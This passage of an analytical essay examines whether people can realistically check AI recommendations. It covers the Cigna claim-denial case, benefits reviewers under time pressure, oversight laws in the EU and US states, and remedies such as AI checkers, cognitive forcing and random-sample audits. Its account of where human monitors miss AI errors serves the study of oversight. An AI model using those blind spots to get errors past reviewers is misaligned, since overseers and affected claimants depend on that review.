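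At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd ruled that the plaintiffs could proceed with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and competed unfairly, given Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead*, 2025). A ruling at this stage doesn't settle what Cigna's doctors did or how long a review should take.

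The number of plaintiffs has since fallen. The judge agreed with Cigna that three of them had no standing to claim that PxDx denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Another left under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) dated 12 August, leaving two named plaintiffs and a proposed class. According to a second *Joint Stipulation* (2026), dated 24 August, the case was still in discovery, when each side hands over documents and questions witnesses. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and the parties had agreed to coordinate its witnesses' depositions with those in a separate class action over PxDx in Connecticut.

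### Job centres and unemployment appeals

In 2014, Polish job centres began using a computer system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what kind of help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but Niklas (2019), in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system*, reports that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The reasons he gives include a lack of time to consider the details, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a belief that the system was objective.

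A low rate of changes doesn't by itself show that the clerks failed to check. If the system had been right 99% of the time, careful clerks would have changed about 1% of the profiles. To find out, somebody would have had to review a sample of cases thoroughly and compare the results. Niklas's account of the clerks' working conditions makes it less likely that they checked carefully, but it doesn't show how many of the profiles were wrong.

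*Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* (Feathers, 2024, Gizmodo) describes Nevada's plan for an AI system that would read transcripts of appeal hearings and recommend a ruling to the referee. Officials said it could cut the time needed to write a decision from several hours to five minutes in some cases, and that no decision would go out without human review. Nevada Legal Services, a lawyers' group that represents claimants, objected that the state would save this much time only if the reviews were cursory.

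The objection is strong, but five minutes of review may catch more here than at Cigna. A referee who conducted the hearing already knows the evidence and may notice at once that the draft has left out a witness, while a reviewer new to the case would have to read the transcript. However, people often discover flaws in their reasoning while writing it down, and a referee who edits a finished draft may miss them. Nevada's figures were forecasts, so they don't show how long referees actually spend.

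### Can human review make a bad system look acceptable?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies on human oversight. He thinks they can do harm even when officials follow them. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Policies let governments use algorithms in important decisions on the condition that a person oversees them.
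2. People can't reliably provide the oversight that these policies call for.
3. So the condition makes flawed algorithms seem acceptable without fixing what is wrong with them.

He adds that oversight policies shift blame to the reviewer. If a clerk approves an algorithm's harmful recommendation, she looks responsible, and the agency that bought the system and the company that built it can blame her because she approved it.

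In the benefits office, each reviewer gets 120 cases a day, of which six are wrong on average. If spending 3.5 minutes on a case gives her a 50% chance of catching an error, she approves an average of three wrong recommendations a day, or more than 600 a year. She could not have spent a few more minutes on every case, so blaming her when one of these errors comes to light could be unfair. She may still look careless, because a few more minutes might have been enough to find that particular error.

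Knight, in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article produced by the company CureIS Healthcare, reports that a June 2026 piece in *The Lancet* observed that having a human in the loop often provides symbolic reassurance rather than substantive protection. Spatola writes of "procedural theater", and cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who argue that the law's distinction between automated and human decisions is too simple because automation bias can distort decisions that a human formally controls.

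The second premise of Green's argument is open to challenge. People often oversee algorithms badly, but the maze experiments showed that they do better when errors are easy to see, so an office could improve its reviews by making errors easier to see. Spatola recommends testing whether reviewers can realistically scrutinise cases under time pressure, and whether they still notice failures after long exposure to the system. He also wants reviewers to be able to use their right to override the system in practice.

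An office can give reviewers more time and still save labor by using AI. Suppose each of the 600 cases would take 30 minutes to decide without the AI. The office would need 300 hours of work a day, or 43 people. With the AI and 10-minute reviews, it would need 15 people, about a third as many. In this example, proper review is impossible because managers decided to employ only five reviewers, and they could change that decision.

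The five reviewers spare about 15 people a day from a wrong decision, which is a good reason to keep them if the office is going to use the AI anyway. But Green worries that the promise of review may have persuaded people to let the office use it. If they had known that reviewers would miss half the errors, they might have insisted on a more accurate system or on having officials decide the cases themselves.

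Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm. This proposal allows for the reply that review can be improved, because an agency that has improved its reviews should be able to show that they catch errors at the pace its staff have to work.

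### What the law requires of reviewers

Several laws now require more than a person's signature. The table compares the main European and American laws on three things a reviewer needs. The entry for the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, includes the data-protection authorities' 2018 guidance.

| Law | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not mentioned | Understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Disregard or reverse the output |
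| GDPR | Not mentioned | Consider all the relevant data | Change the decision |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Not mentioned | Review each denial individually | Medical director exercises independent judgment |
| California regulations | Not mentioned | Analyse the output and other relevant information | Make or change the decision |
| Colorado's Act | Not mentioned | Consider available primary evidence and know the main factors behind the output | Approve, modify or override |

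Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who can get benefits. It requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A court might decide that "support" includes enough time, but the article doesn't state this.

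The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. In most cases, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the rule doesn't set how long each review must take. If the benefits office had to do the same, its workload would double to 200 hours a day, and the same five reviewers would have less than two minutes for each review.

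None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has said exactly how companies should provide the oversight or who should do it.

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects, with some exceptions. According to the guidance, having someone approve each decision does not exempt an organisation from this rule if that person's involvement is only a token gesture.

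Courts have taken a similar view. Amsterdam's Court of Appeal ruled in 2023 on a case brought by Uber drivers who lost access to their accounts after software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company hadn't shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. So Article 22 can still apply when a bank clerk approves the decision.

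Arizona's law is closer to the Cigna case. Since July 2026, a medical director has had to review each denial individually before a health plan rejects a claim as medically unnecessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and cannot rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Signing 50 unopened claims at once would probably not meet this standard. It is less clear whether opening each file for 20 seconds would, because the law sets no minimum time.

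California's regulations take effect on 1 January 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover a tool only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A company can therefore avoid the rules by employing such a reviewer, which gives it a reason to employ one but also to spend as little as possible on her.

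### Colorado's presumption about scores

Colorado has gone further, in rules that its Department of Law adopted on 19 November 2026. They implement the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies when the output of an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision about a person, such as whether to hire them. The Act defines meaningful human review and bars the reviewer from defaulting to the system's output, but it doesn't specify how much time the reviewer should have.

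Rules on employers' use of tools that assess people reportedly consider whether the reviewer had enough time. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. If a tool scores, ranks or recommends a person and the employer looks at the result before or during the decision, the rules presume that the result influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this by showing that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial other information and had the "time reasonably necessary" to do it. That person's authority and relevant expertise also count.

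In one example in the rules, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies to her, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. She can't rebut it if she simply hires the candidate at the top of the AI's list.

This puts the burden of proof on the employer, which knows how many cases each reviewer handles. If the benefits office were a private company, its own figures would count against it, because they show that a proper review takes 10 minutes and its staff have 3.5 minutes. But the passages Staney quotes don't forbid 3.5-minute reviews. If the company failed to rebut the presumption, the only consequence would be that the Act applied, so it would have to tell people about the tool, explain adverse decisions and offer a review to those who ask.

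Evidence that the employer has gone against the tool's output also helps to rebut the presumption. This shows that reviewers can disagree with the tool, but it is a poor measure of how carefully they check. If a tool is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it in 95% of cases, and a careless one could match that rate by rejecting 5% at random. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that people at a public hearing in October disagreed about what to conclude when the tool and an independent reviewer reach the same result.

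National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026) describes an earlier proposal that avoided this difficulty by accepting evidence that the reviewer had recorded her own judgment before seeing the output. That is better evidence of independence, but deciding the case herself first would use up much of the time the tool was meant to save.

People who receive a decision may still learn little about how it was reviewed. An August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) included a sample notice to a student with the words "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision". The student couldn't tell from this whether the review took 10 minutes or 10 seconds.

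The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Colorado can't enforce it immediately because the AI company xAI is challenging it in court, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the Act, and the state can't enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

The Act also wouldn't give more time to reviewers like the Cigna doctors and state unemployment referees described above. It generally exempts organisations, including health insurers, that are covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, and the Department of Law says it doesn't apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026).

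People can ask for a human review after an adverse outcome in the decisions that Colorado's rules cover. Staney reports that the company must finish the review within 45 days and may not use AI to help with it. However, National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the company only has to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable", which depends partly on the cost of reviewing. A company that refuses must support its refusal with specific evidence.

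Reviewing decisions only on request makes the caseload much smaller. Suppose a company turns down 120 of its 600 applicants each day and 5% of them ask for a review, the share of patients Cigna expected to appeal, according to Rucker and colleagues. That makes six reviews a day, and one person could spend an hour on each. The other 114 applicants get no second look, even though some of those decisions may be wrong. To ask for a review, an applicant has to read the notice, suspect a mistake and find the time to object, so this works worst for people who have little time to check.

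## What could make checking feasible?

A remedy can help people who have little time by making a check more likely to catch an error or by making the check shorter. Many proposals do only one of these. Some help people catch more errors by making them think for longer, which is little use to a benefits reviewer with 3.5 minutes per case. Others save time, but people then miss more errors.

### Explanations and sources

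The most familiar proposal is to have the advisor explain its answers. The maze experiments suggested that this helps mainly when people can verify an answer faster by reading the explanation than by working it out alone. Zheng and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. Both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions, which is a drawback because a follow-up question is one of the few quick ways to find out what an answer left out.

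A counterfactual explanation, which states what would have changed the recommendation, might help with relevance. The shopper's advisor could add that it would have recommended barn eggs if she had put the hens' health first. She could read that in five seconds and learn which of her values the advice depended on. The explanation wouldn't protect her against omissions, because an advisor that never found the housing order can't tell her that the order would have changed its advice.

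### Information without a recommendation

If people follow recommendations too readily, designers could leave the recommendation out and have the AI only organise the facts. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested this with 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians. In 12 simulated cases drawn from real emergencies, the clinicians decided whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. For each case, they listened to a report of about 90 seconds and then had 30 seconds to finish answering.

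The clinicians had no AI support in three of the cases. In another three, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the other six, the same display added recommendations at the end, a quarter of which were deliberately wrong.

With both information and recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as with no AI. With information alone they were 1.26 times as high, which could easily be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.79 to 1.98). The display with recommendations therefore improved decisions, and neither display made people detectably slower. Whether information alone helps remains an open question, because the difference between the two displays could also be due to chance.

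The recommendations may have helped less than these odds suggest. In about a third of the decisions, the clinician had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. After a correct recommendation, clinicians changed a wrong answer to the right one only 15 times. The answers they settled on while the report was still playing were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in the cases with information alone, although the two displays looked the same at that point. The 64% is inflated because it leaves out mistakes that clinicians later corrected, but 15 corrections are probably too few to explain the whole gap, so chance may account for some of the benefit.

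An information display can also mislead. One surgical resident worried that it might "de-emphasize information that is not given". A list of findings looks complete, much like the shopper's three well-cited reasons. These clinicians also knew how to use the findings. If the shopper's advisor gave her only facts about eggs, she would have to weigh them herself, which is part of what she wanted help with.

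Showing people an AI's explanation without its recommendation may help them learn, so they may need less time to check its advice later. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on choosing nutritious food, in which people who saw only the AI's explanations learned more than people who had no AI. People who made their own decision and then saw a recommendation showed no measurable learning.

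### Questions before the answer

An advisor can also ask what the user wants before it answers. The shopper's advisor might ask whether she cares more about the hens' health or their time outdoors, and her reply would help it decide which facts are relevant.

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with everyday choices, such as earbuds and apartments, these questions saved people time but made them less careful. People who answered two questions first accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% for people who got the answer immediately. They also accepted more of the correct answers (76% versus 61%) and less often asked for changes to suit their tastes. They felt the assistant understood them better and saw less need to double-check, although their general trust in it was not detectably higher.

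People were most likely to miss errors in the parts of the answer that the questions had covered. For example, the assistant asked whether someone wanted to install a smart lock themselves, then recommended a lock that suited their reply but would arrive after their deadline. People named the error in 23% of such answers, compared with 37% when the error was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about. Perhaps a person who has just discussed the installation feels that it is settled.

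The questions could still be worthwhile if they improve the advice. On these figures, they would have to prevent a quarter of the advisor's errors to make up for the less careful review, since accepting 52% of 75 faulty answers lets through 39, the same number as accepting 39% of 100.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the system itself should run extra checks on the parts it has asked about. It could also follow its answer with one more question, such as whether the delivery date fits the deadline. The question would take the user a few seconds to answer and would direct her to a place where people tend to miss errors, but the researchers haven't tested this idea.

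### Several advisors at once

Someone who asks three chatbots instead of one might notice a problem when the answers differ. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 people in Japan. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. They answered alone, read predictions and explanations from one, three or five AIs, and then answered again. Each AI was right in 70% of cases.

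People did a little better with advice from three AIs than from one on two tasks. On the income task, they got 73.7% of their final answers right with three AIs and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, the typical scores were 68% and 64%. Scores did not clearly improve on the reoffending task, and five AIs were not detectably better than one on any task.

The next table shows how people with three AIs reacted when their own first answer conflicted with the majority's.

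| Task | Kept a correct answer, all three AIs wrong | Kept a correct answer, two AIs wrong | Changed a wrong answer, all three AIs right | Changed a wrong answer, two AIs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

A single dissenting AI made people much more likely to stand by a correct answer, but also less likely to correct a wrong one. People seem to have treated disagreement as a reason to stick with what they already thought rather than to find out who was right. When five AIs split three to two, consulting them brought no detectable improvement.

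Reading three explanations also takes about three times as long as reading one. Software could reduce the reading time by showing only the points where the advisors differ, and Tsuchiya and Baba suggest something similar.

Their tasks gave every AI the same facts about each person, so they couldn't test cases where one AI mentions a fact that another leaves out, which is when several advisors might be most useful. Suppose each of three chatbots independently has a 40% chance (an invented figure) of mentioning the housing order. The chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. The shopper would then have a specific fact to look up, which she couldn't have found by rereading an answer that left it out.

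### Making people answer first

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can rely on the AI, usually by having them record their own answer first. It can reduce overreliance, but Mastrianni and colleagues note that it can also make people less willing to accept recommendations, right or wrong, and that users tend to find such systems less useful.

Having people answer before they see the AI's advice may only change what they stick to when they are short of time. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments that together suggest this. In one, people saw the AI's prediction first, and those with less time were less likely to move far enough away from wrong predictions. In the other, people answered first, and those with less time were less likely to move from their own answer to the AI's. In a third experiment, by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure were faster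 and about as accurate when they saw the recommendation before deciding rather than after.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), a commentary for executives, summarises a less encouraging result from a randomised trial that *npj Digital Medicine* published in November 2026. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, and lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. One group had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer. Neely reports that this did not improve performance, and that in the final stage this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first.

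The 13-point gap is weak evidence that forcing does harm. Neely gives no measure of how likely the gap is to be due to chance, and 48 people divided into groups is a small sample. The researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in the final stage, which may have made it unusually hard to form a good first opinion. Neely adds that 38% of the physicians were still in training and that real systems seldom fail so abruptly. The trial does, however, give reason to doubt that forcing will reliably protect people from a failing advisor.

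Only six of the 48 physicians (12.5%) volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked them directly. Yet in the final stage every correct answer contradicted the AI's advice, so the physicians must have rejected that advice more often than not. It seems that people can repeatedly disagree with an advisor without concluding, or at least without reporting, that something is wrong with it.

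Having people make their own choice before they see the advice does little about omissions. If the shopper writes down her choice first, she will write "free-range" and feel surer when the advisor says the same. Forming a view also takes time that she may not have.

### An assistant that asks questions and gives no verdict

SocrAI, the Socratic assistant that Rodríguez-López and Rueda favour, goes much further in making people think. Lara and Deckers proposed it in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2019), and Lara developed the idea in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021).

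The user first proposes an answer to her moral question, and SocrAI then questions her facts, concepts and reasoning. It tells her what the main ethical theories imply about the issue and asks her to imagine how the other people involved think and feel. It can also monitor her physical and mental state, warn her about anything that might impair her judgment, and suggest how to carry out her decision. It is meant to stay neutral about which values she should hold.

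Lara defends this design by appealing to autonomy, which he understands as governing oneself. An autonomous person, on his account, has thought about her values, identifies with them and has the resolve to act on them. Lara thinks an advisor that applies the user's own values, such as the one Giubilini and Savulescu propose, does too little for her autonomy, because once she has entered her values she only has to accept or reject the result. She needn't understand how the advice follows from her values, so without the advisor she would decide no better than before. He adds that she is unlikely to reconsider her values if an apparently reliable system keeps basing its advice on them. With SocrAI, she does the reasoning and reaches the conclusion herself, and Lara expects her to need the assistant less as she improves.

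Lara and Deckers give another reason to keep the person involved, which is that a person can notice when an unexpected fact is relevant. They imagine Geoff, who grew up eating mussels and finds some unknown animals on a beach that look like mussels. As he is about to put them into boiling water, they say "cook me". Geoff might be so struck by this that he stops, but Lara and Deckers argue that a computer can only go by features that somebody specified in advance. This argument has lost some of its force since 2019, because a language model has no fixed list of features and might well treat the animals' speech as important. Still, the example shows that a fact can matter even if nobody thought to list it, and why it helps to have someone looking who can be surprised.

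Whether SocrAI would help the shopper catch errors depends partly on what information it has. It would probably ask what she means by "animal welfare", which her chatbot had decided without telling her. If it had information about the housing order, it could also ask whether her choice would change if the hens were indoors. Without that information, it couldn't ask, and a long, thoughtful conversation might leave her more confident in a choice based on a false belief. Lara's argument that users would learn to decide better is also theoretical, and he doesn't report a test of it.

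SocrAI clearly takes too much time. If it asked eight questions and the shopper needed two minutes for each, choosing eggs would take her 16 minutes. She would also have to be unhurried enough to remember what she said three questions ago, so that she could see that her latest answer contradicts it. SocrAI might warn the man with the toddler that he is too distracted to decide well, but he already knows that, and his benefit claim is due in an hour.

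Lara accepts that the process is demanding and often unpleasant. He thinks it will appeal only to people who share, to some extent, Socrates' belief that an unexamined life is not worth living. Even people with that motivation may not have the time.

The time could be a good investment for a person who has it. If an hour spent working out what she wants for hens saved the shopper five minutes on each later decision, she would recover it after 12 decisions. (These figures are invented.)

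### A second AI as the checker

If users don't have time to check AI advice, someone or something else could do it. The cheapest option is a second AI that reads the first one's answer and flags possible errors. The user spends almost no time on checking unless the second AI flags something.

An AI checker could also make human review more efficient. In the invented benefits office, 30 of the day's 600 recommendations are wrong, and five reviewers who spend 3.5 minutes on every case catch about 15 of them. Suppose the checker flags 80% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the correct ones, which is 24 + 57 = 81 cases. If the reviewers spend 10 minutes on each flagged case, they use 13.5 hours in total and catch about 21 errors, assuming the same relationship between review time and errors caught as before. That leaves more than 20 hours for the other cases.

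This depends on the checker detecting errors that the advisor didn't. Suppose half of the errors come from something the two systems share, so the checker never flags them. It then flags only 12 of the 30 errors, and the reviewers catch about 10 of those. If they spend the rest of their day on random unflagged cases, they catch about four more, for a total of about 14, which is no better than without a checker.

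Two AI systems might share blind spots because they learned from much the same text, are versions of the same model, or search the same websites. In late November 2026, a checker that looked up the free-range rules in the official guidance would have found the outdated 16-week limit and confirmed the advisor's mistake. If three advisors are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in 2.7% of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they always make the same errors, all three will be wrong in 30% of cases. A user who sees three matching answers can't tell whether the advisors' errors are independent. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that because anyone can copy an AI cheaply, several agents could create an "artificial majority" and use it to steer people.

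A checker from a different company that uses a different search engine should share fewer blind spots with the advisor. Amani and colleagues found that chatbots' search engines favoured different sites, which makes answers harder to compare but helps with checking. It also helps if the checker points to evidence, since a verdict alone gives the user nothing to verify.

### Auditors and random samples

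Professional auditors could check a random sample of an AI advisor's answers on behalf of everyone who uses it. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Price, a legal scholar who wants evaluations of medical AI to depend less on overextended clinicians. Experts would spot-check products already on the market or audit random samples over time. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price said monitoring should cover the human and the AI together, since a good system can still produce bad decisions if people use it badly.

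Sampling is efficient because the sample size needed doesn't grow with the number of users. If an advisor is wrong in a share p of cases, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and a higher error rate would make it lower still. So if auditors check 300 random cases and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

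This is the rule of three, which Lijo also used in advising individual users. If a sample of n cases contains no errors, the upper limit for the error rate p is about 3 ÷ n, because (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 5% when n × p is close to 3. The limit is 3% for an error-free sample of 100 and 0.1% for one of 3,000. If the auditors find errors, the limit is higher. In a sample of 300, it is about 1.6% with one error and about 2.1% with two.

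Auditors can check far more cases than one user could. If they spend two hours on each of 300 cases, the audit takes 600 hours. For a system that makes a million recommendations, that is about two seconds per recommendation, far less time than a user would need to open one source.

The reasoning assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, finding no errors in a sample of 300 shows that the rate of recognisable errors is below 1%, so the true rate could be as high as 2%. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites older research in which experienced physicians failed to overrule between 33% and 48% of the wrong advice a system gave them about mammograms. If auditors missed errors at those rates, the upper limit on the true error rate would rise from 1% to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Auditors might catch more errors if they judged each case before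 seeing the AI's answer, which is practical for 300 cases but not for every recommendation.

Organisations can measure how good their checkers are. Neely recommends planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the checkers catch. If they catch 40 of 50, they probably recognise about 80% of errors of that kind, so the 1% limit after a clean sample rises to 1.25% (1% ÷ 0.8). To test whether checkers notice omissions, an organisation could delete a relevant fact from a good answer. However, planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, because whoever plants them has to think of them first.

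### When the system or the world changes

The rule of three also assumes that the system stays the same after the audit, but a company may update its model the following week. The facts may change too, as they did for free-range eggs when the housing order began.

Auditors can deal with part of this by sampling continuously. If they check 10 random cases a day and the error rate jumps to 20%, they have an 89% chance of seeing at least one error on the first day. If it rises slowly to 2%, the chance on any one day is only 18%, but over 30 days it is more than 99%. Most of the physicians in the heart-sound trial didn't report that their AI had deteriorated, and each saw only their own cases. An organisation that collects results from thousands of cases is much better placed to notice, and Neely writes that the trial's researchers recommend controls at that level.

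A low average error rate can hide a group of users for whom the advisor is usually wrong. Suppose an advisor on benefits gives wrong advice to everyone who has recently moved house, and these people make up 0.5% of its users. A random sample of 300 users would include none of them about 22% of the time, and the advisor would then pass. The man with the toddler has just changed his address, so the result would falsely reassure him. Auditors can sample such a group separately, but only if they already suspect it is at risk.

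All this costs money. Price told Michigan Law that well-resourced institutions such as Harvard will be able to put the most effort into getting such systems right, and that policymakers, non-governmental organisations and academic medical centres should develop shared standards for the rest. A small clinic or local advice centre couldn't pay for 600 hours of auditing, but it could use someone else's published audit if its clients resembled those in the sample.

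### Whose values should the auditor use?

Auditors can establish whether a statement is true, but not whether it was relevant to each user. In medicine, BMJ Future Health (2026) raises the question of who interprets the accuracy and relevance of an AI's outputs for individual patients.

Auditors who understand animal welfare differently would disagree about how serious it is to leave out the housing order. Adding auditors wouldn't settle this, because the disagreement isn't about what the advisor did. If they voted, the shopper would learn what most auditors care about. An error rate of 1% would then mean that the advisor fails the auditors' standard one time in 100, but it might fail the shopper's much more often.

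Testing the advisor with invented shoppers whose values are stated would avoid part of this problem. But it would show little about how well the advisor serves a shopper who types only "animal welfare" without explaining what she means.
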